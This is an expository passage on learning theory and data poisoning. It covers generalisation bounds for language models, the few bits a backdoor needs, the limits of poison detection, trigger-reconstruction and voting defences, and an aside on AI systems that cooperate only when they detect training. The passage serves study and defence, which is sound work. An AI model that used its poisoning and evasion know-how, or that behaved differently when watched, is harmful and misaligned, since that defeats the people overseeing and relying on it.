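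Many settings of the parameters give the same predictions, but counting them only once would not tighten the bound enough. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can fit training data with random labels. Suppose a set of networks can fit any assignment of two labels to n examples. If coin tosses decide the labels, the fitted network makes no training errors, yet its risk is one half. The finite-set bound has to hold for every distribution, including this one, so a gap that depends only on the set, n and δ must be at least 0.5.

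Another idea is to count only the networks that training produces from real data. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter gave examples in which this fails too. Each trained network had low risk, but Nagarajan and Kolter could construct another sample, as typical as the training sample, that the network got almost entirely wrong. Any bound on the gap between empirical error and risk that holds for all these networks on every typical sample must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1.

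### Weighting the models in advance

Both results concern bounds that give every model in the set the same gap. The union bound allows the gaps to differ, because it only requires the K failure probabilities to add up to at most δ, and the engineers can divide δ among the models as they like.

Suppose they give each model h a weight P(h) before they see the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. They then allow model h to break its limit with probability P(h) · δ. Hoeffding's inequality turns this allowance into a gap for that model, and the allowances add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

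risk ≤ empirical error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, call this step a "prior weighted union bound". Equal weights of 1/K give the ordinary bound. If the company gives half the weight to one favourite filter and divides the rest equally among the other 999, the favourite's gap on 10,000 e-mails falls from 0.022 to 0.014, and the gap for the others rises only to 0.023. The bound is valid even if the weights reflect nothing true about e-mail, though a poor choice makes it loose.

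For neural networks, researchers usually base the weights on description length. They fix a code that writes each model as a string of bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. A model whose string has b bits gets the weight 2^(−b), so ln(1/P) is about 0.69b. These weights add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) review in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* The inequality holds because 2^(−b) is the chance that a series of fair coin tosses, recorded as bits, begins with a particular string of b bits. The series can begin with at most one string in the code, so these chances cannot add up to more than 1.

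Theorists call the result an Occam bound because models with shorter descriptions get smaller gaps. The length of the whole list no longer matters. A network with billions of parameters can have a small gap if someone finds a short description of it. The description can rely on information fixed in advance, such as the network's design and the random numbers from which training starts.

### Bounds for language models

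In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used this bound to obtain the first informative guarantees for language models. They treated each document as one independent example and measured how often a model fails to predict the next token. Researchers call a bound on this error rate vacuous if it is no lower than 99.99%, the error rate of guessing tokens at random.

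To get short descriptions, the researchers trained models that could differ from a random starting point only along a small number of randomly chosen directions. They then rounded and compressed the resulting coordinates. For a model with 124 million parameters, the bound on next-token error was 96.4%, barely better than guessing, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. The same network trained normally predicted much better, but its bound was vacuous.

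Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained much better figures by counting tokens instead of documents, using an inequality that allows each token to depend on earlier ones. They then needed only to round the parameters of existing LLaMA2 models to two bits each. The 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion bits, and the text collection has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the gap is roughly √(0.69 × 14/2,400), or 0.06. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it is about 0.20.

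These bounds limit the average error on next tokens drawn afresh for the contexts already in the training text. This is a narrower quantity than risk because it excludes new contexts.

Finzi and colleagues bounded the same kind of quantity for the Pythia models, using an inequality that gives smaller gaps when the loss varies little from token to token. In a typical case, the gap it gives is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), compared with a training loss of about 2 and a loss of about 11 for random guessing. The bounds improve as models grow, because a larger model's loss varies less from token to token and rises less when its parameters are rounded.

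The tightest recent results for large models come from fine-tuning, where only the change to an existing model needs to be described. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) used compact changes to fine-tune models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. With about 300,000 labelled examples, they guaranteed error rates of at most 16.9% to 22.6% for models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning gave only vacuous bounds, because its changes took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe. The compact changes increased the measured error by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

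In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) did something similar for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a model with 4 billion parameters without limiting its description length, then trained a highly compressible version to imitate it. Only the second version's description counts in the bound. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

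Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, left the original network unchanged. They trained a simpler substitute with a good bound, then measured how often the two disagree on unlabelled data. The original's error is at most the substitute's error plus the rate of disagreement. This gave error bounds below 50% for two language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, one of them a smaller relative of BERT. Their substitutes needed only about 2 kilobytes.

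| Source | Model | Error | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues | GPT-2 type, 124 million parameters | Next token | 96.4% | 99.99% |
| Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues | GPT-2 type, 849 million | Next token | 96.5% | 99.99% |
| Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues | LLaMA2, 7 billion | Next token, training contexts only | 47.5% | 99.99% |
| Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues | LLaMA2, 70 billion | Next token, training contexts only | 58.3% | 99.99% |
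| Bazinet and colleagues | Image network, compressed substitute | One of ten classes | 35.1% | 90% |
| Lamb and colleagues | Safety judges, 0.6 to 8 billion | Safe or unsafe | 16.9% to 22.6% | 50% |

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts features inside the model instead of parameters. It reports a bound of 13.60 bits per token for Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 17.97 for random guessing.

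A tight bound of this kind may still fail to explain why a network generalises. *Position* (2025) examined an earlier compression bound for image networks and found that the bound's numerical value came mainly from the errors that compression introduced, while its complexity term hardly changed with the size of the training set. The bounds are still valid, but this finding means that they describe the compressed network better than the original.

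### The length of a backdoor

All these bounds limit the average error over the distribution that produced the data. Zhu and colleagues state that theirs apply only when the model meets the same distribution in use as in training. If the data contain poison, the guarantee covers the mixture of clean and poisoned data. As with the spam filter, even the tightest bound on average error on clean data doesn't restrict what the model does with a trigger that never occurs in that data.

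Under the method of Bazinet and colleagues, a backdoored network can get nearly the same guarantee as its harmless substitute, because the two may agree on almost all unlabelled data without the trigger.

A filter with a short description can still contain a backdoor. A secret exception makes the filter more complicated, but the exception can be very short. Naming one of the 15,104 different words in the film-review data takes 14 bits, and a phrase of 20 letters takes about 94. If the code has a compact way to write exceptions, roughly 100 bits are enough to specify the phrase and the label it should trigger.

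For a filter from the list of 1,000, those 100 bits raise ln(1/P) from 6.9 to 76.2. With a million training e-mails, the gap grows from about 0.002 to 0.006. With 10,000 e-mails, it grows from 0.022 to 0.063, a more noticeable increase, but the bound is still far from vacuous.

A company could also use description length to choose a filter, by picking the one with the lowest bound. Suppose the backdoor changes nothing on clean mail. With 10,000 training e-mails, the backdoored filter's gap is 0.041 larger than its harmless twin's, so the company would choose it only if it got about 410 more of those e-mails right. With a million e-mails, it would have to get about 4,100 more right. The attacker in the running example has only 100 e-mails, so this rule would reject the backdoor.

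Another standard rule offers much less protection. In the two-part code that Yang and colleagues describe, the learner minimises the total bits needed to write down the model and then the labels with the model's help. If a filter gives its chosen label a probability of 97%, a label it gets wrong takes about 5 more bits to write down than one it gets right. About 20 poisoned e-mails are therefore enough to make the learner add a backdoor that takes 100 bits to write down, however many clean e-mails there are.

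Nobody knows how many bits a backdoor takes in a real network. Lamb and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a change in behaviour can be described in few bits. One of their configurations describes the whole change to a model with 8 billion parameters in 80 bits, using a two-bit number for each of 32 layers and one 16-bit scale. But that change adapts a safety judge to new data, and they did not look for backdoors.

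Compression also seems unlikely to remove a backdoor reliably. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues trained small models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random. As they rounded the parameters more coarsely, the models lost the ability to reproduce the random sequences much faster than the others. A trigger that always has the same effect is a regular pattern, so it may well survive compression that erases individual training examples, although this experiment did not test triggers.

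A backdoor that was already in the model before fine-tuning adds nothing to the description, because the bound takes the starting model as given and counts only the bits needed to describe what fine-tuning changed.

### How much each view loses

The objection only partly weakens the view that poisoning reduces accuracy in proportion to the share of data poisoned. The term η stays the same because it does not depend on the size of the model set. The developer can replace the vacuous gap with the gap for a single model on held-out data. With 10,000 test examples, that gap is 0.012, even for BERT. The clean error is then at most the test error plus η plus 0.012, if the attacker controls no more than a share η of the test set.

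The guarantees that compare all the models in the set are less useful for neural networks. A held-out test cannot show that the chosen network is close to the best one in the set. Choosing models at random, which protects against an attacker who knows the next message, can add as much as √(2η ln K) to the error. For BERT, this term is below 1 only if the attacker controls less than one in about 5 billion examples.

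The view that average error is the wrong thing to bound doesn't depend on the gap being small, so a loose bound doesn't weaken it. The argument also applies well to large networks, because a network that can fit random labels probably has plenty of capacity to memorise a backdoor.

The bound's looseness most weakens the view that it applies to the poisoned examples themselves. For the BERT experiments, its limit on the attacker's error is about 7,000 with 25 poisoned reviews and about 4,500 with 59. The limit correctly falls as the attacker adds examples, but it is thousands of times too large to rule anything out. It therefore can't explain why the attack succeeds less than half the time with 25 poisoned reviews and 89% of the time with 59. An attacker who can send messages to the finished model can get a useful guarantee by testing it. If 100 fresh triggered messages all succeed, the attacker's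 error is below 3% with 95% confidence. But this test measures only one model and doesn't predict what training will produce.

Weighting may tighten the attacker's bound. The weights must be fixed without regard to the poisoned examples, but they can depend on the clean data if the clean data and the poisoned examples are independent. One can therefore describe the poisoned network by its difference from the network that clean training would have produced. If that description took 100 bits, and the poisoned network fitted all its poisoned examples, 250 of them would limit the attacker's error to about 29%, and about 720 would limit it to 10%.

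Those numbers are much closer to the experimental ones, but the calculation assumes a short description without showing that one exists. Training on poisoned data changes almost every parameter slightly, so an exact description of the difference would be very long. Until someone finds a short description of a network that behaves like the poisoned one on triggered inputs, the finite-set theorem gives no numerical guarantee for backdoors in networks like BERT.

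## Whether a defender can check or restore the assumption

A company that doubts its training data can still collect a small sample it trusts. After training ends, its own staff could pick 1,000 e-mails at random from the company's mail servers and label them by hand.

### What a trusted sample shows

For one fixed filter and 1,000 trusted e-mails, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the filter's clean error is at most 0.039 above its error on the trusted e-mails. If the filter mislabels 3% of them, its clean error is probably below 6.9%. The bound covers only the one model that training produced, so it holds whatever happened during training and however large the model is. It does require that the attacker did not know the trusted e-mails in advance, because the attacker could then have used the poison to steer training towards a filter that does well on those e-mails but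 not on others.

The sample is of little use against a backdoor. If one clean e-mail in 10,000 contains the trigger, the probability that a sample of 1,000 includes at least one such e-mail is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. The company would need about 30,000 trusted e-mails to raise that to 95%, and the single mistake on the triggered e-mail would then be one among roughly 900 ordinary mistakes.

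Comparing error rates on trusted and suspect mail does not help much either. In the earlier example, the filter without the backdoor had an error of 3% on clean mail and 3.97% on the poisoned mixture. With 1,000 trusted e-mails, the measured clean error has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so a gap of 0.97 points could be chance. For the filter with the backdoor, the two rates were 3% and 2.97%, so the gap is even smaller when the attack has worked.

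The company could also discard the suspect mail and choose among its 1,000 filters using only the trusted e-mails. This restores every premise of the theorem, but with n = 1,000 trusted e-mails the gap is 0.070. Keeping the 10,000 suspect e-mails and adding η to the bound gives 0.032, so the suspect data are worth keeping for clean error. The trusted data are better for backdoors. Two filters that differ only on the attacker's phrase have the same error on the trusted e-mails, so the poison cannot influence the choice between them, though the company might still pick the backdoored one by chance.

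### Detecting poison without knowing the attack

The company could test the data instead of the filter. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked how well any such test can work. In their model, a fair coin flip determines whether the n training examples are all clean or come from a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, like the one described earlier, and a detector must identify which case holds. They make the task easier by assuming that the clean and poisoned distributions overlap by at most a small share β.

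The paper also compares detectors with different amounts of information. The weakest has only the trained model and some extra clean examples. A stronger one has the training data and the exact clean distribution. The impossibility result covers even this stronger detector, so it holds no matter how many clean examples a defender collects.

If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and an attack on which it does no better than guessing. If there are X possible examples, a detector that errs with probability at most α on every attack needs at least about

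√(β · X · ln(1/(2α)))

training examples. For α = 10% and β = 0.1%, that is about 60 for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and about 3.4 billion for Adult, a table of census records. For MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, it is more than 10⁹⁴².

The square root comes from the birthday problem, as a simple case shows. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all X possibilities, and the attacker draws poisoned ones evenly from a secret, randomly chosen subset of size βX. If no example repeats, a poisoned sample looks just like a clean one to anyone who doesn't know the subset. Repeats are rare until the number of draws approaches √(βX).

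A defender can detect poisoning when X is small enough for them to count how often each example occurs. But even with only ten possible examples, the sample size that Pichler and colleagues prove sufficient is about 2.7 million, for a poisoned share of 1% and the same α and β.

These results concern a detector that must work against every attack. Knowing something about ordinary data or the attack can make detection easier. If the company knows that ordinary mail never contains a certain phrase, it will notice 100 e-mails that do. Defences that remove repeated elements also rely on an assumption about the trigger. The definition of an attack also favours the attacker, because the poisoned examples must be different but need not change what the model learns. Examples scattered over a random subset would meet this definition but might not install a usable backdoor. Pichler and colleagues do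 construct one attack that both fools a particular detector and moves the classifier's boundary. The detector looks at the data along a single direction, and the attacker shifts and relabels half of 150 points without changing the distribution along that direction.

They conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attack or the data. They also observe that almost all published defences report results only for backdoored models, so those results don't show how often the defences raise false alarms on clean models.

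### Training against every permitted trigger

Manoj and Blum show what a company can do if it knows the set of changes the attacker might use as a trigger, and if none of them alters the correct label. For images, the set could be every change too faint to matter to a person. The company counts a filter as wrong on an e-mail if any change in the set would make the filter mislabel that e-mail. Choosing the filter with the fewest such errors is a form of adversarial training.

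Suppose a training set contains 100 triggered advertisements labelled "legitimate", and half of the clean mail is spam. A filter with the backdoor fits those 100, but it fails on about half the sample because adding the trigger to any clean advertisement fools it. A filter that ignores the trigger correctly classifies every permitted version of every clean e-mail and is wrong only on the 100 poisoned ones. The lowest achievable error is therefore about 1%, compared with zero for an untouched sample. The company can reject the data because of that 1%. If it accepts the data because 1% is within its tolerance, the filter it has found resists the trigger.

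Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough data, the company will with high probability either reject the training set or obtain a model that resists all the permitted triggers. Their proof applies a uniform bound to this stricter kind of error, with the VC dimension in place of ln K. In a trial on MNIST, the stricter error on the training set rose with the share of poisoned images, and models with a low stricter error on the training set also had a low one on test images.

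The theorem assumes that some model in the set makes no errors on clean data under any permitted change. A real filter that fails on 3% of clean mail would show a 4% error rate with the poison, and the company might not know which rate to expect. Finding the best model under the stricter count can also be computationally infeasible.

The same paper connects deleting poisoned examples with learning a model that resists triggers. If at most a third of the examples are poisoned, filtering yields a resistant model as long as the filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and some model fits the remaining set well under the stricter count. The filter need not delete every poisoned example. Conversely, if a learner produces a resistant model despite a poisoned share of 2η, a defender can turn it into a filter for a poisoned share of η, provided that η is at most a sixth. The resistant model disagrees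 with the attacker's labels, which helps to identify the examples that carry them. Under these assumptions, a defender who tries to avoid filtering by using a better learner is therefore solving the same statistical problem.

### Checking one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a different task, which is to judge whether a particular input is a trigger. They define a game with four steps:

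1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original model from a known set.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second model from the set, which gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction u of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must tell which.

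The game includes no training data, so the attacker may alter the model by any means. The defender can inspect the model and run it on random inputs.

Their defence adapts the vote of Hanneke and colleagues. The defender draws a batch of about 1/(5u) random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, trains a new model on them, and records the new model's output on the suspect input. The defender repeats this with many batches and raises an alarm if most of the new models' outputs differ from the suspect model's. At most about one batch in five contains an input on which the attacker changed the output, so most of the new models learn the original behaviour.

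With enough batches, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most about 15du, where d is the VC dimension of the model set and u is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. For d = 10 and a backdoor that changes one answer in 10,000, the defender uses batches of 2,000 inputs and errs at most 1.5% of the time. If the backdoor changes 1% of answers, the bound exceeds 1. Christiano and colleagues prove that no defence can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, whatever the model set. They get almost the same bound by picking a model at random from those close to the suspect one, much as Chornomaz and colleagues pick among accurate filters.

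The trigger must be random. If the attacker knew it before choosing the original model, the original could already give an odd answer on the trigger and the altered model could lack it, so the defender could not tell which model had been altered. Because the rule draws triggers from the ordinary distribution, the theorem does not cover a phrase that never occurs in clean mail. The defence might still work against such a phrase, because new filters trained on mail without it would probably ignore it.

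The optimal defence takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the model set, the same vote gives a fast defence. For some sets, a defence can be faster than any learner. For example, evenly distributed inputs rarely reach a very deep leaf in a decision tree of limited size, so the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf the suspect input reaches.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence does noticeably better than guessing for the set of all programs of moderate size (circuits of polynomial size). The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random, reverses its output on one input, and obfuscates the program so that nobody can efficiently find the exception. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though trained networks may be hard to read in a looser sense. They study backdoors as an analogy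 for an AI system that cooperates only when it detects that it is in training. The trigger for such a system is not random, and they warn that a defence based on retraining may reproduce the behaviour it is meant to expose.

### Reconstructing the trigger rule

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data, and cannot write the program, cannot plant an obfuscated backdoor. The attacker supplies examples whose labels depend on a trigger rule, the condition that decides whether an input is triggered. Training on these examples produces a model that misbehaves on new triggered inputs and behaves normally on others. Anyone who can see whether the model misbehaves can therefore use it to classify inputs as triggered or not, which means the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples.

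A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. An attacker also cannot use efficient training on poisoned labels to install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. Making the rule depend on a secret key does not help the attacker, because the key can affect the model's weights only through those labels.

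The argument, like the attacker's own sampling guarantee, requires the training examples to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. It does not cover clean-label poisoning, because the triggered training examples all belong to the target class and the later inputs do not. It also does not cover attacks that edit the weights or tamper with the randomness of training.

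Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was triggered if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was triggered if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker fine-tuned a model to write a fixed hostile sentence for triggered lists. The defender fine-tuned the same base model, on equally many labelled lists, to say whether a list was triggered, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

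| Rule | Triggered training examples | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 49% to 52% | 48% to 54% |
| Easy | 100 | 53% to 62% | 51% to 59% |
| Easy | 1,000 | 68% to 83% | 67% to 79% |
| Easy | 10,000 | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Hard | 10,000 | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. The models had memorised many of these examples without finding the rule.

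There are 1,024¹⁶ hard rules, so ln K is about 111, and the finite-set bound for flawless models guarantees 90% accuracy from about 1,140 examples. Ten thousand examples are therefore plenty. But the bound assumes that the list of rules can be searched, and the attacker has no practical way to do that.

In a second experiment, an input was triggered if it contained all k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. The attacker and the defender needed nearly the same number of examples to reach 95% accuracy. That number was measured in roughly threefold steps, and the two never differed by more than one step. Kaneko also tried three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

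All of this assumes that the defender has labelled triggered examples. Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem, and notes that an attacker can make it hard by using rare or obscure triggers. Part of the second experiment tested a way to get them. An existing search method, Piccolo, looked for strings that made the backdoored model produce the hostile sentence, and the model's own responses supplied the labels. With one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, it took about one step more data. With nine, some runs failed to reach 95% within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did.

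Even this test gave the defender a considerable advantage, because the search used the exact hostile sentence as its target. A company that suspects its spam filter has been poisoned doesn't know what to search for. Its training data contain 100 triggered e-mails, but if it could identify them, it could delete them. The result is more useful once an attack has begun and users have reported advertisements that got through. The company can then learn the rule from those advertisements and block new variants, and no cryptographic trick in the labels will prevent this.

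### Voting over separate parts of the data

Some guarantees need no random sampling. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use the same kind of vote as Gao and colleagues, with k models trained on separate parts of the data. A fixed function of each example's content decides which part it goes to, so adding or deleting an example changes only one part and at most one vote.

Suppose the company splits its 10,000 e-mails into 500 parts of about 20. On a new message, 380 models vote "spam" and 120 vote "legitimate". The lead is 260, and each switched vote reduces it by two, so at least 130 votes must switch before the answer can change. An attacker who added 100 e-mails could have changed at most 100 votes. Without those e-mails, "spam" would still have won by at least 280 to 220.

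The certificate does not hold if an intruder replaced 100 e-mails. Each replacement deletes one e-mail and adds another, and the two may belong to different parts, so up to 200 votes could have switched.

The calculation starts from the data the company has, poisoned or not. The company needs only an upper limit on how many e-mails the attacker added or removed. The calculation then covers every data set within that many additions or removals of the company's data, including the clean one. It has no failure probability δ and requires no assumption about where the e-mails came from.

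The certificate also applies to each message separately, whereas an average over messages could miss a rare trigger. If a message contains the attacker's phrase and the lead is large enough, the filter gives the same answer it would have given without poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this protects against backdoors provided that the trigger would not fool a cleanly trained model by itself.

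This defense reduces accuracy because each model is trained on little data. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi for three image collections. The last column shows how many training images can be added or deleted with half of the test images still correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
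|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

Fifty examples are enough to learn digits but not photographs, and splitting CIFAR-10 into more parts lowers both accuracy and robustness. Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the attacks Yu and colleagues ran on it used hundreds.

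If the attacker can change only labels, every model can learn features from all the images, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 at an accuracy of 89.0%.

Splitting the data may be close to the best possible defense. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least s clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than about n/s poisoned examples in a data set of n, up to a constant factor. Voting reaches this limit with parts of about s examples, provided that each model uses its data as efficiently as possible. The tolerable number of poisoned examples would then grow in proportion to the data set, so a fixed number of poisoned documents, which seems to be enough against ordinary training, would eventually fail against a vote.

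### Recent certificates

The standard certificate assumes that one changed example can switch a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label changes each model can withstand. If ten models vote eight to two, an attacker must switch at least three votes, so the standard method guarantees the result against at most two changed labels. If each vote takes at least 40 changed labels to switch, the attacker needs at least 120.

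On CIFAR-10, for the median test image, ten parts with this information tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 parts without it. That weakens the case for splitting the data very finely. But the method covers only changed labels, and its exact calculations are for idealised networks of infinite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the existing alternative for ordinary networks as so loose that it often becomes vacuous after a few steps of training.

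Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend voting to language models, which vote on each token. They distinguish between keeping the output unchanged and preventing a particular harmful output. Suppose 60 of 100 models vote for "approve", 35 for "review" and 5 for "transfer". An attacker can replace "approve" with "review" by switching 13 votes, but must switch 29 to make "transfer" win, because "transfer" has to overtake both of the others. A user who fears only an unauthorised transfer therefore gets a much stronger guarantee.

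They certified an agent's calls to software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The main drawback is that many models have to run for every token. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and even a unanimous vote would need more than 500 models to protect against that many. Training that many large models from scratch is infeasible. Developers can split the fine-tuning data instead, but if all the voters start from the same pretrained model, any backdoor in that model will be in all of them.

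### Penalising sensitivity to the input

A defence that needs less computation trains a single model with a modified loss. A backdoor makes the output change sharply when someone adds a small pattern to the input. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) discourages this by adding to the training loss a penalty proportional to the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A larger penalty makes the model respond less to small input changes of any kind.

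This weakens the backdoor, but it also makes the model fit its training data less closely. Granziol proves that in kernel regression, a standard mathematical model of very wide networks, the training error strictly increases as the penalty grows. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy and then the attack success rate for a 110-layer image network with 2% of its training data poisoned.

| Penalty | After 90 passes through the data | After 450 passes |
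|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% and 82.1% | 84.2% and 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% and 72.0% | 82.3% and 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% and 6.6% | 79.1% and 70.7% |

The largest penalty nearly eliminated the attack in the shorter runs. Longer training with that penalty recovered 3.9 percentage points of accuracy, but the attack success rate rose from 6.6% to 70.7%. The long run with the largest penalty and the short run with the middle one both reached an accuracy of about 79%, and the long run was hardly safer. Granziol concludes that the penalty and data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the images) can together make networks immune to poisoning, but the long run used both and the attack still succeeded most of the time.

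The paper also states that no defence can eliminate poisoning without losing expressive power. Its theorem covers only this penalty in kernel regression, so the general claim remains unproved.

According to the same analysis, a strong backdoor usually leaves a visible spike in the curvature of the loss along the direction of the trigger. But if the model's internal features for a triggered input are almost identical to those for the poisoned training examples, the spike can shrink towards zero while the backdoor keeps nearly its full effect. Halving the distance between these features cuts the spike to about a quarter. In the experiments, attacks became effective at a smaller share of poisoned data than was needed for the spike to reveal the trigger.
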